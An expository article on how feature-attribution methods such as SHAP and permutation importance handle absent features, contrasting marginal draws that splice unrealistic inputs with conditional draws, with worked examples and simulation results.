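# Conditional sampling of absent features in feature attribution

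## Background: Shapley values, absent features and baselines

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how far it moved the output up or down. Many of these methods calculate the number by working out what the model would output if some features were unknown, which requires stand-in values for those features. Conditional sampling draws these values from cases that resemble the present one in the features still known. A simpler and widely used rule draws them from the whole dataset.

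Suppose a bank's model uses income, existing debt and age to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default. The estimate averages 10% over all applicants. For one applicant it is 30%, and the bank rejects the application. An attribution divides the 20-percentage-point difference among the three features, for example +14 for debt, +8 for income and −2 for age. This applicant's record is the explained input, the data point whose prediction the attribution explains.

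If the model were a plain weighted sum, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3$, one could take $\beta_i x_i$ as the attribution of feature $i$. However, this product compares the applicant's value with zero, which often has no particular meaning. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model in which one feature is gender. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1. For linear models, measuring from the average instead, as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, removes this dependence on the coding. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no such coefficients, so the usual method is to remove features and measure how the output changes.

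### Taking a feature away from a trained model

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 existing methods that work by removing features. They include LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, and permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled across the data. Most models cannot run with a feature literally removed, because a trained model is a function of all its inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe such a model as "undefined on partial input". For example, dropping the debt term from a weighted sum has the same effect as setting debt to zero, which is a favorable value. A decision tree that splits on debt has no branch to follow when debt is blank.

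One way to get predictions from a subset of features is to train a separate model for every subset. This takes eight models for three features and over a million for twenty, and the result describes those models rather than the one being explained. Another way is to train the model from the start to handle missing features, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists. For a finished model, the usual approach is to fill in the missing values. The features kept at their observed values form a coalition, written $S$. The others are absent features, and the baseline is the value, or distribution of values, that replaces them.

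Covert and colleagues list many baselines that researchers have tried, including zeros, defaults chosen by the user, blurred pixels, values drawn uniformly from a feature's range, and values drawn at random from real data. A fixed value is rarely neutral. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, where a level of 0 would mean a dead patient rather than an unknown value. Similarly, when the baseline is an all-black image, black pixels receive no attribution, even if they make up the object in the picture.

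### The Shapley value

Once there is a rule for filling gaps, the model has an output for every coalition. Write $v(S)$ for that output, and call $v$ the value function. The loan model then yields eight numbers, from $v(\emptyset)$ with nothing known to $v(N) = f(x)$ with everything known, and the remaining job is to boil them down to one number per feature. The most popular recipe comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to share out what a team of players earns together. With features as the players, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

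$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $|S|$ is the size of the coalition. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is a probability: if the features join one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ are already there when $i$ arrives. For debt in the loan model the weight is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/3 for arriving last, and 1/6 each for arriving when only income or only age is known. So a Shapley value is a feature's average effect over all the orders in which features can join.

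A case small enough to do by hand comes from Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, the explained input is $(5, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. The four coalition values are

$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 5^3 = 125, \quad v(\{2\}) = 1^3 = 1, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 6^3 = 216.$$

Feature 1 adds 125 if it joins first and $216 - 1 = 215$ if it joins second, which averages to 170. Feature 2 adds 1 if it joins first and $216 - 125 = 91$ if it joins second, which averages to 46. The two shares sum to 216, as they should. The features are worth 125 and 1 on their own and produce a surplus of 90 together, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

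Shapley proved that only one sharing rule satisfies four axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states them in the notation of feature attribution. The shares add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets nothing (dummy). If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).

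The uniqueness proof relies on the fact that any value function that is zero when no features are present is a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value when every member of some group $T$ is present and is zero otherwise. In each game, the dummy axiom gives features outside $T$ zero, while symmetry and efficiency give each member of $T$ an equal share. By linearity, each feature's attribution is the sum of its shares across the games. The cube is the sum of three such games, whose groups are feature 1 alone (with value 125), feature 2 alone (1) and the pair (90).

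All four axioms are conditions on how to divide $v$. They do not restrict the choice of $v$, and for a machine-learning model many choices are possible.

### Three value functions

Most papers handle absent features in one of three ways. Below, $x_S$ denotes the explained input's values for the features in the coalition $S$, $\bar{S}$ the set of absent features, $x'$ a fixed baseline and $X$ a random data point.

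| Value function | Formula | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$ | baseline Shapley, BShap |
| Marginal expectation | $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$ | interventional, off-manifold, random baseline (RBShap) |
| Conditional expectation | $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | observational, on-manifold, conditional expectations Shapley (CES) |

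A fixed baseline needs one run of the model per coalition. The marginal expectation averages over many runs, each using absent values taken from a random row of the data, regardless of the known values. These absent values are a marginal draw, and the resulting mix of two applicants' values is a spliced input. The conditional expectation averages over conditional draws, which come from the distribution of the absent features given the known ones. Suppose the coalition contains only income, and the applicant earns $200,000. A marginal draw may supply the debt and age of a student with a weekend job, while a conditional draw supplies those of somebody who also earns about $200,000.

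The name "interventional" is slightly misleading. Chen and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey that the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the things in the world that those inputs describe.

When the features are independent, the known values carry no information about the absent ones, so the conditional and marginal distributions are the same and the two expectations agree. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, the explained input $(1, 1, 1)$, and normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. With independent features, both versions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3.

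Now let $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$. The marginal attributions stay at 1, 2 and 3. With conditional sampling, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ also raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, so feature 2 contributes $2 + 3\rho$ if it is added before feature 3 and $2 - 2\rho$ if it is added after. The average is $2 + \rho/2$, and feature 3 similarly gets $3 - \rho/2$. At $\rho = 0.8$, these are 2.4 and 2.6. Conditional sampling therefore makes correlated features share credit. Whether they should is still disputed, especially when the model does not use one of them.

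### SHAP and its independence assumption

The method that made Shapley values popular in machine learning is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced together with a software package. They define SHAP values with the conditional expectation. They then note that exact computation is hard, and simplify in two optional steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})] \;\approx\; f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar{S}}])$$

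The first step assumes that the features are independent, and the second assumes that the model is linear. This line contains all three value functions, the last of which uses the feature averages as a fixed baseline. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose estimator, relies on the independence assumption. Covert and colleagues list marginal draws as the default in the SHAP software.

The approximation sign is misleading here because income, debt and age are not independent. When features are dependent, the middle expression is the exact value of a different quantity from the left-hand expression, and more computing time would not reduce the difference between them.

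The double definition still causes confusion. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites Lundberg and Lee for the conditional expectation and describes it as standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites the same paper for the marginal expectation and describes that as the most common choice. Both citations are defensible. According to the SHAP documentation, the software's explainer for tree models uses marginal draws by default if the user supplies a background dataset. Without one, it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by how many training examples went down each, which roughly approximates the conditional version. Two analysts with the same model and the same applicant can therefore get different kinds of Shapley value if only one of them supplies a background dataset.

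Sundararajan and Najmi survey earlier versions of Shapley values, including ones based on retrained models, uniform random values, conditional expectations, the distribution implicit in a tree, and fixed baselines. They argue that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is harsh but hard to fault, because the theorem gives a unique sharing rule for each value function but doesn't determine which value function to use.

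Even "random values from the data" is ambiguous, because the values can be drawn jointly or separately for each feature. In one example, two binary features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the model multiplies them. The model's average output over the data is 0.5, but it falls to 0.25 if each feature is drawn separately from its own column, as some methods do. For the input $(1, 1)$, the total to be divided between the features is therefore 0.75 with separate draws and 0.5 with joint draws.

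They prefer the fixed baseline, for which they prove a uniqueness theorem whose axioms constrain the model $f$ directly. Someone still has to choose the baseline, though they see this as partly an advantage. If the baseline for a rejected applicant has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

Shapley values still come in many variants. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight of them on credit, income, health and fraud data, with 37 people reviewing cases. No variant made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations made them more confident.

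### The data manifold

The difference between marginal and conditional draws is easiest to picture geometrically. Adults can be 1.50 or 1.95 metres tall and can weigh 45 or 130 kilograms, but hardly anybody is 1.95 metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms, so a scatter plot of height against weight is a slanting cloud rather than a filled rectangle. The region of input space where real data lie is called the data manifold, and it is often much smaller than the whole space.

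Frye and colleagues make the idea precise by supposing that $n$ features arise from a smaller number $d$ of hidden variables, so that $x_i = g_i(z_1, \dots, z_d; \epsilon_i)$ with some noise $\epsilon_i$. If the noise is small, a data point can move in only $d$ directions and still look like data. The features then obey $n - d$ constraints of the form $\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$.

For example, body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A table with columns for height, weight and BMI therefore has $n = 3$ features but only $d = 2$ free quantities, and every real row satisfies the constraint $\text{BMI} - \text{weight}/\text{height}^2 = 0$. The data form a surface in three-dimensional space. Most real constraints are looser, and noise spreads the data into a band around the surface, as it does with height and weight alone.

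For a person who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms, a draw of BMI conditional on height and weight can only be 24.9. A marginal draw takes the BMI of some other person in the table, so the resulting input usually has an impossible combination of height, weight and BMI.

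## How random draws create impossible inputs and force extrapolation

A marginal draw combines values from two rows of a table. Suppose the loan applicant is 24, earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, and the coalition contains only age. The software keeps the age of 24 and copies the income and debt from another row chosen at random. If that row belongs to a 58-year-old who earns $140,000 and owes $310,000 on a house, the resulting input is a 24-year-old with a $140,000 income and a $310,000 debt. The software runs the model on this input, repeats the process with other rows, perhaps 100 in all, and averages the outputs to estimate $v(\{\text{age}\})$.

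Only two of the loan model's eight coalitions need no splicing. When every feature is known, the input is the applicant's own record, and when none is known, it is an unaltered row of the data. The other six coalitions use spliced inputs, 600 in total with 100 background rows. The share of coalitions that need splicing grows with the number of features. A Shapley value averages the difference between $v(S \cup \{i\})$ and $v(S)$, and both terms come from spliced inputs unless feature $i$ is added first or last, which has probability $2/n$ with $n$ features. For a model with 20 features, 90% of the weight in every Shapley value therefore falls on comparisons between two sets of spliced inputs.

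### How often the result is unrealistic

Splicing does no harm when features are independent. Otherwise the harm depends on how strong the dependence is, and is easy to calculate for two normally distributed features.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.9. Real points then cluster around the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ has variance $1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$ and standard deviation 0.447, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by less than 1.34 (three standard deviations) in 99.7% of real points. Splicing takes $x_1$ from one row and $x_2$ from another. This removes the covariance, so the difference now has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The two values differ by more than 1.34 in about 34% of spliced points, compared with 0.3% of real points.

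For correlation $\rho$, the share of spliced points beyond that limit is $2[1 - \Phi(3\sqrt{1-\rho})]$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Correlation | Spliced points further out than 99.7% of real ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 76% |

By this measure, weak correlations have little effect and strong ones have a large effect. The figures are averages over all explained inputs, which hides a difference between ordinary and unusual cases. If the explained input has $x_1 = 0$, almost all the $x_2$ values that occur with it lie between −1.31 and 1.31, and 19% of marginal draws fall outside that range. If it has $x_1 = 2$, the range is 0.49 to 3.11, and 69% of the draws fall outside it. Rejected applicants and suspicious transactions are often unusual cases, so the inputs that most need explaining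 can get the least realistic comparisons.

Normal distributions have no hard edges, so these points are merely very unlikely, but other splices are impossible. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the examples of a person who graduated from high school before being born and a resident of Los Angeles County who also lives in Idaho. Splicing medical records can produce patients whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than their systolic pressure, or whose minimum oxygen saturation is above their average. A programmer could write rules to exclude these cases, but Mase et al. point out that there is no reliable way to say exactly where a data distribution ends, and most unrealistic combinations don't break any written rule.

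Columns calculated from other columns, such as body mass index, make the problem worse. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a gamma-ray astronomy model that classifies flashes of light in the atmosphere using the size, width and length of their images, and a density, $\log_{10}(\text{size}/(\text{width} \times \text{length}))$. If a random draw gives an event the width of another event, twice its own, the density should fall by 0.30. But the density column stays the same, so the model has to classify an event whose density doesn't match its size, width and length.

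Marginal draws can create impossible inputs even when features have low correlation, so checking a correlation table is not enough to rule out the problem. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, constructed two features as the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, but every real pair lies on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. For a pair spliced from two different rows, that sum can be anything from 0 to 2.

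### One donor row or several

In the loan example, income and debt came from the same 58-year-old, so they match each other but not the applicant's age. If each feature were drawn separately, the 24-year-old applicant might instead get the homeowner's $310,000 debt and a student's $9,000 income. Separate draws break the relationships among the absent features as well as their relationship to the known ones.

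Drawing each absent feature separately breaks more pairs of features than drawing them all from a single row. Ten features form 45 pairs. If five features are known, a single-row draw breaks the 25 pairs that have one known and one absent member, while separate draws also break the 10 pairs of absent features, for a total of 35. If only one feature is known, a single-row draw breaks 9 pairs and separate draws break all 45. Even when nothing is known, separate draws produce spliced inputs, whereas a single-row draw produces a real one. Chen and colleagues describe the single-row method as the milder assumption, because it requires only that known features be independent of absent ones. They suggest this may be why it is more common.

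The labels are easy to confuse. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) uses "joint marginal" for draws from a single row, while Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use "joint-marginal" for separate draws and "marginal" for draws from a single row.

### Shuffling a column is the same operation

Permutation importance looks quite different from a Shapley value. It describes a whole dataset rather than one prediction, and it needs no coalitions. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst runs the same model before and after shuffling the column of feature $j$, and the rise in error is

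$$\text{VI}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[ L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

where $L$ is the loss (for example, the squared error), $y_i$ is the true outcome for row $i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its $j$th value replaced by the one that the shuffle $\pi$ assigns to it.

After the shuffle, each row keeps its own values for every feature except $j$, whose value comes from some other row. This is a marginal draw with the coalition $N \setminus \{j\}$, done once for every row. The calculation then compares the model's outputs with true outcomes instead of reporting them directly, but the model receives the same kind of spliced input.

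*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model whose features include gender and pregnancy status. Suppose the data contain 500 men and 500 women, and 26 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column reassigns the 26 positive entries at random, so on average 13 of them go to men. The importance score for pregnancy then depends as much on the model's output for pregnant men as on its output for pregnant women, although the model was never trained on any pregnant men.

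### A simulation with a known answer

Unrealistic inputs would be tolerable if the models still gave sensible outputs for them. To find out, one needs a case where the right importance scores are known in advance. Hooker and Mentch built one, and kept it when Siyu Zhou joined them for an expanded version of the paper. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019, with a journal version in 2021), generate data from the equation

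$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \epsilon$$

where the noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1. All are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which a Gaussian copula links. To use a Gaussian copula, one draws a pair of normal variables with the desired correlation and converts each to its percentile. The features then stay uniform but move together. The correlation was either 0 or 0.9.

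For a linear model, theory gives the right scores. The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a model $f(x) = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_j \hat\beta_j x_j$ that least squares has fitted to the data. With squared error as the loss, the average permutation importance over all possible shuffles is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{VI}_j] = 2N\,\hat\beta_j^2\, s_j^2$$

where $s_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$ across the $N$ rows. The proof is short. Replacing $x_{ij}$ with a shuffled value $x_{ij}^\pi$ changes the squared error in row $i$ by

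$$\hat\beta_j^2 (x_{ij} - x_{ij}^\pi)^2 + 2\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\hat\beta_j(x_{ij} - x_{ij}^\pi).$$

The second term, summed over the rows, averages to zero because least-squares residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. In the first term, the original and shuffled values each vary around the same mean, which gives the factor of 2.

No other feature appears in the result, so correlation makes no difference to it. A linear model does extrapolate to the spliced inputs, but its slope there is the same as everywhere else. Per observation, a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, and its importance comes to $\beta_j^2/6$:

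| Features | Coefficient | Importance per observation | Rank (10 = most important) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 4 to 8, tied |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

Hooker and colleagues then fitted three kinds of model to 2,000 observations: a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes, and a linear regression. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks. With independent features, all three models reproduced the order in the table, including the tie. With a correlation of 0.9, only the linear regression did. For the forest and the network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger. The result was the same whether they used the training data or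 Breiman's original out-of-bag version, which scores each tree only on rows it was not trained on.

Flexible models and correlated features cause trouble only in combination. A flexible model with independent features gives the right order, and so does a linear model with correlated features. But flexible models and correlated features are both very common.

More data helps only partly. In a second experiment the authors lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should rank below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation at all pushed $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the three stronger features. For weak correlations the error disappeared as the sample grew. For strong ones it shrank, but the average rank of the pair never fell below 5, even though its correct value is 4. (The running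 text gives 5 as the theoretical value. The caption to the figure has 4, which agrees with a count of the coefficients.)

These errors could harm feature selection. A common procedure fits a model, drops the least important feature, and repeats. In this example, it would keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$, which largely duplicate each other, and could drop more predictive features.

The journal version also makes a distinction that the 2019 draft lacked. Permutation importance changes each feature on its own, even when that is unrealistic. This happens even if the true function is known perfectly, and whether it is acceptable depends on what the score is for. In the linear example, it gives a defensible answer, the familiar "effect of changing $x_j$ with all else fixed". A separate error arises when one applies the measure to a model learned from data and treats the result as an estimate of the true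 function's importance. The simulation isolates this second error because the true function and its scores are the same at both correlations. Someone auditing a deployed model might reply that they only want to describe that model, not the true function. Hooker and his coauthors set that purpose aside, and the reply has some force, but the audit would still describe behavior on inputs that the model will hardly ever receive.

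### What forests and networks do in empty corners

A simplified example with two features shows where the error comes from. The outcome is $y = x_1 + \epsilon$, with noise of standard deviation 0.05, so $x_2$ has no effect on it. The two features have a copula correlation of 0.9, so 200 training points lie in a band along the diagonal of the unit square, and the top-left and bottom-right corners are nearly empty. Shuffling $x_2$ spreads the points over the whole square, including those corners.

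A decision tree divides the square into rectangles, called leaves, and its prediction for any point is the average outcome of the training points in the same leaf. Suppose the shuffle moves a real point at $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$, in the top-left corner, where the correct prediction is still 0.1. That corner has no training points, but every leaf must contain some, so the leaf that covers the corner must extend to the diagonal band. The prediction will be about 0.1 if the leaf extends down to points where both features are small, but about 0.9 if it extends right to points where both are large.

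The forest averages over trees of both kinds. If, say, a quarter of them have leaves that extend to the right, the forest predicts $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.3$. The squared error is 0.04, which is 16 times the variance of the noise. Permutation importance counts this as a loss of accuracy from shuffling $x_2$, so a feature that does nothing gets a positive score. The paper's contour plots of the average forest also show this effect. The contours should be vertical because only $x_1$ matters, and they nearly are within the data, but they bend toward the diagonal outside it.

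A tree would avoid this if it never split on $x_2$. But a random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so some splits use $x_2$ in place of $x_1$. The forest loses little accuracy on real points, because $x_2$ is a good substitute for $x_1$ in the training data.

This accounts for the irrelevant feature, but in the ten-feature simulation $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter equally and both rise in importance. The paper gives a second cause: correlated features together carry a stronger signal and so attract more splits. At a copula correlation of 0.9, the ordinary correlation between the two uniform features is about 0.89. When $x_1$ goes up by one unit, $x_2$ tends to go up by 0.89, so $y$ rises by about 1.89 on average. To a tree choosing where to split, $x_1$ then looks like a feature with a coefficient of 1.89, larger than the 1.5 of $x_{10}$.

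Neural networks fail differently from trees. When 100 networks were trained on the same two-feature problem, the standard deviation of their predictions was small along the band and large in the corners. Training doesn't determine what a network outputs in the corners, so its predictions there are arbitrary. High-degree polynomials similarly swing wildly outside the range of their data. Permutation importance measures squared error, which increases with random deviations in either direction, so these arbitrary predictions also inflate the importance scores.

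The result for networks is less certain than the one for forests. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-feature simulation with the same sample size and number of repetitions, but in different software. The forest again inflated the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at a correlation of 0.9, but the neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. The network predicted new data about as well as the linear regression, with a mean squared error of 0.01, which is the variance of the noise. It had probably learned a function very close to the true plane, and so extrapolated correctly. How badly a network predicts in the corners apparently depends on how it is fitted, and is hard to know in advance.

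### Measuring the extrapolation directly

In a forest, a point with a shuffled feature can share its leaf with distant training points. Foote and Krizanc measure this by averaging, over all trees, the distance from the shuffled point to the training points in its leaf. Shuffling even an independent feature gives some distance, so they add a column of random numbers to the data before training as a baseline. For each observation, they compare the distance after shuffling the feature with the distance after shuffling the random column. They then use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two labels within each pair, to check whether the average difference could be due to chance.

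They tried this on simulated data with eight features. One design had two groups of three correlated features and two independent features. In the group with a correlation of 0.75, the test detected clear extrapolation and permutation importance was far too high. In the group with a correlation of 0.25, there was little extrapolation or excess importance. This fits the calculation above for normal features, where raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the share of extreme splices from 0.9% to 13%. The sine and cosine pair also failed the test.

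They judged what counted as "too high" against a conditional version of permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among similar cases. That comparison mixes the two effects that Hooker and his coauthors separate, because the conditional score would be lower for correlated features even if the forest had learned the true function. The leaf distances are better evidence because they measure only extrapolation.

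On a standard dataset of 178 Italian wines, the test gave low p-values for proline, flavonoids, color intensity and alcohol. These features had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance and were among the most important by the ordinary score. However, distances become less informative as the number of features grows, and in simulations with up to 250 features and at most 150 observations, the test increasingly failed to distinguish dependent features from independent ones. Gene expression data usually have thousands of dependent features, far more than the test can handle directly.

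### When the outputs leave the scale altogether

A forest's predictions can be wrong in the corners, but they are averages of training outcomes, so they can't fall outside the range of those outcomes. Other models have no such limit, including one closely related to the linear regression that Theorem 1 covers.

Borgonovo and his coauthors fitted several models to the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas of Boston by 13 features such as crime rate, tax rate and the share of land zoned for large lots. The outcome is the typical house price in thousands of dollars, with a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 84. The most accurate model on test data, a linear regression that included the product of every pair of features, had an $R^2$ of 0.92 and a typical error of about 2.7. Shuffling the large-lot column raised the model's mean squared error by about 220, more than twice the error from predicting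 the average price everywhere. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic values, the increase was 0.72.

The products are the likely reason. Mase and colleagues plot crime rate against large lots for the same data, and the real points lie close to the two axes, since areas with large lots have little crime and areas with much crime have no large lots. The product of the two is therefore close to zero for real areas, so the data barely constrain its coefficient, and a poor estimate does not harm predictions for those areas. Shuffling creates areas with many large lots and a great deal of crime, where the product is large and the coefficient matters. Least squares does not prevent this problem, because Theorem 1 applies only to models in which each feature has a single constant slope.

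Shapley values from marginal draws were no better. House 63 in the data has a price of $8,800 and a predicted price of $6,000, but its tax rate received a Shapley value of $448,000. For one of the spliced inputs used to compute that value, the regression predicted a price of −$1 million. The efficiency axiom still holds, so large negative attributions must cancel the large positive ones, and the attributions for highway access went as low as −$400,000. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem", citing Hooker and Mentch and illustrating it with spliced images of handwritten digits.

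The other two models of the same data were much less affected. Restricting the shuffling changed the forest's scores little. The neural network's unrestricted importance for highway access was about four times the restricted value, but its most important features remained the same. The forest was the least affected of the three models on the Boston data, although it was the worst in the ten-feature simulation. The size of the error depends on the model, the data and how the features depend on one another, and an ordinary importance chart doesn't show it.

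### Partial dependence and individual curves

Two popular kinds of plot use the same operation. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve takes one row of the data, changes feature $j$ step by step across its range while holding the row's other values fixed, and plots the model's output. A partial dependence plot is the average of these curves over all rows:

$$\text{ICE}_{i,j}(x) = f(x, x_{i,-j}), \qquad \text{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, x_{i,-j})$$

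where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the values of row $i$ on all features except $j$. Despite its name, an ICE curve involves no conditional draws. The partial dependence plot is in fact a picture of the marginal value function. Its height at the applicant's own age is $v(\{\text{age}\})$, the same average over borrowed incomes and debts as before.

For a purely linear model, both plots are reliable whatever the correlation, because the remaining parts of Theorem 1 show that every ICE curve and the partial dependence plot are straight lines with slope $\hat\beta_j$. For flexible models, most curves start where there is data and extend into regions where there is none. In the two-feature example, the ICE curve for $x_2$ that starts from the point $(0.1, 0.1)$ should be flat at 0.1. Instead, the forest's curve climbs, because it crosses the empty corner on its way to $x_2 = 0.9$, and some of the trees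 use predictions from the far end of the band there. Averaging the curves leaves the error in place and makes it harder to spot, because the partial dependence plot merges the realistic and unrealistic parts of each curve into a single smooth line.

Hooker and colleagues found both effects in their simulations. The ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere. For neural networks, the curves for $x_1$ varied far more from one fit to the next when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated. The effect on forests was more subtle. A forest's curves normally flatten near the ends of a feature's range, where the leaves can only average points from further in, but the curve for $x_1$ flattened less when the features were correlated. A reader comparing it with the curves for the independent features would conclude that $x_1$ had a stronger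 effect, even though the coefficients were equal.

One partial remedy is to draw each ICE curve as a solid line only where the value of $x_j$ is realistic given the rest of the row, and as a dashed line elsewhere. The paper's own plots do this, using the known copula to find the limits. With real data, finding those limits would require estimating the distribution of one feature given the others. Averaging only the solid parts into a new partial dependence plot could be badly misleading, according to the paper. At $x_1 = 0.1$ the average would cover only rows where $x_2$ is also small, and at $x_1 = 0.9$ only rows where it is large. The curve would rise partly because $x_2$ had changed, but the plot would show the whole rise as an effect of $x_1$.

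## How conditional draws restore consistency

The conditional value function that Frye and colleagues recommend, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, averages the model's output over whole data points that could occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data of the impossible combinations this excludes. If a person's marital status is "never married", a marginal draw can fill in the relationship column with "husband", while a conditional draw takes that column's value only from people who never married.

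### One changed step

Conditioning changes only how the Shapley calculation chooses replacement values. When only the loan applicant's age of 24 is known, the income and debt come from another 24-year-old instead of a 58-year-old homeowner. When age and income are known, the debt comes from another 24-year-old who earns about $30,000.

The two coalitions that need no splicing keep their values, so $v(\emptyset)$ is still 10%, $v(N)$ is still 30%, and the feature attributions still sum to 20 percentage points. The values of the other six coalitions change, which changes how the 20 points are divided among the features.

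According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal draws show how the prediction would change if somebody forced a feature to take another value, while conditional draws show how the expected prediction changes when somebody learns the feature's value. Learning that an applicant is 24 also gives information about their income and debt, and conditional draws take that information into account.

Marginal draws can use the same 100 background rows for every coalition. Conditional draws take more work because they require estimating a different distribution from data for each coalition. The loan model needs six of these distributions, and a model with 20 features needs over a million.

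### Two correlated features, by hand

Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and let the features be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $r$. If $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ has a normal distribution with mean $rx_1$ and variance $1 - r^2$. Because the model is linear, only the mean affects the average output. The four coalition values are then:

| Coalition | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
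|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $\{1\}$ | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1 + r\,b_2x_1$ |
| $\{2\}$ | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2 + r\,b_1x_2$ |
| $\{1,2\}$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ |

Feature 1 joins first half the time and second half the time, so with conditional draws its Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(b_1x_1 + r\,b_2x_1\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(b_1x_1 - r\,b_1x_2\bigr) = b_1x_1 + \tfrac{r}{2}\bigl(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2\bigr).$$

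Feature 2 gets $b_2x_2 - \tfrac{r}{2}(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2)$. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) derives the same formula for a model with one gene and one disease variable.

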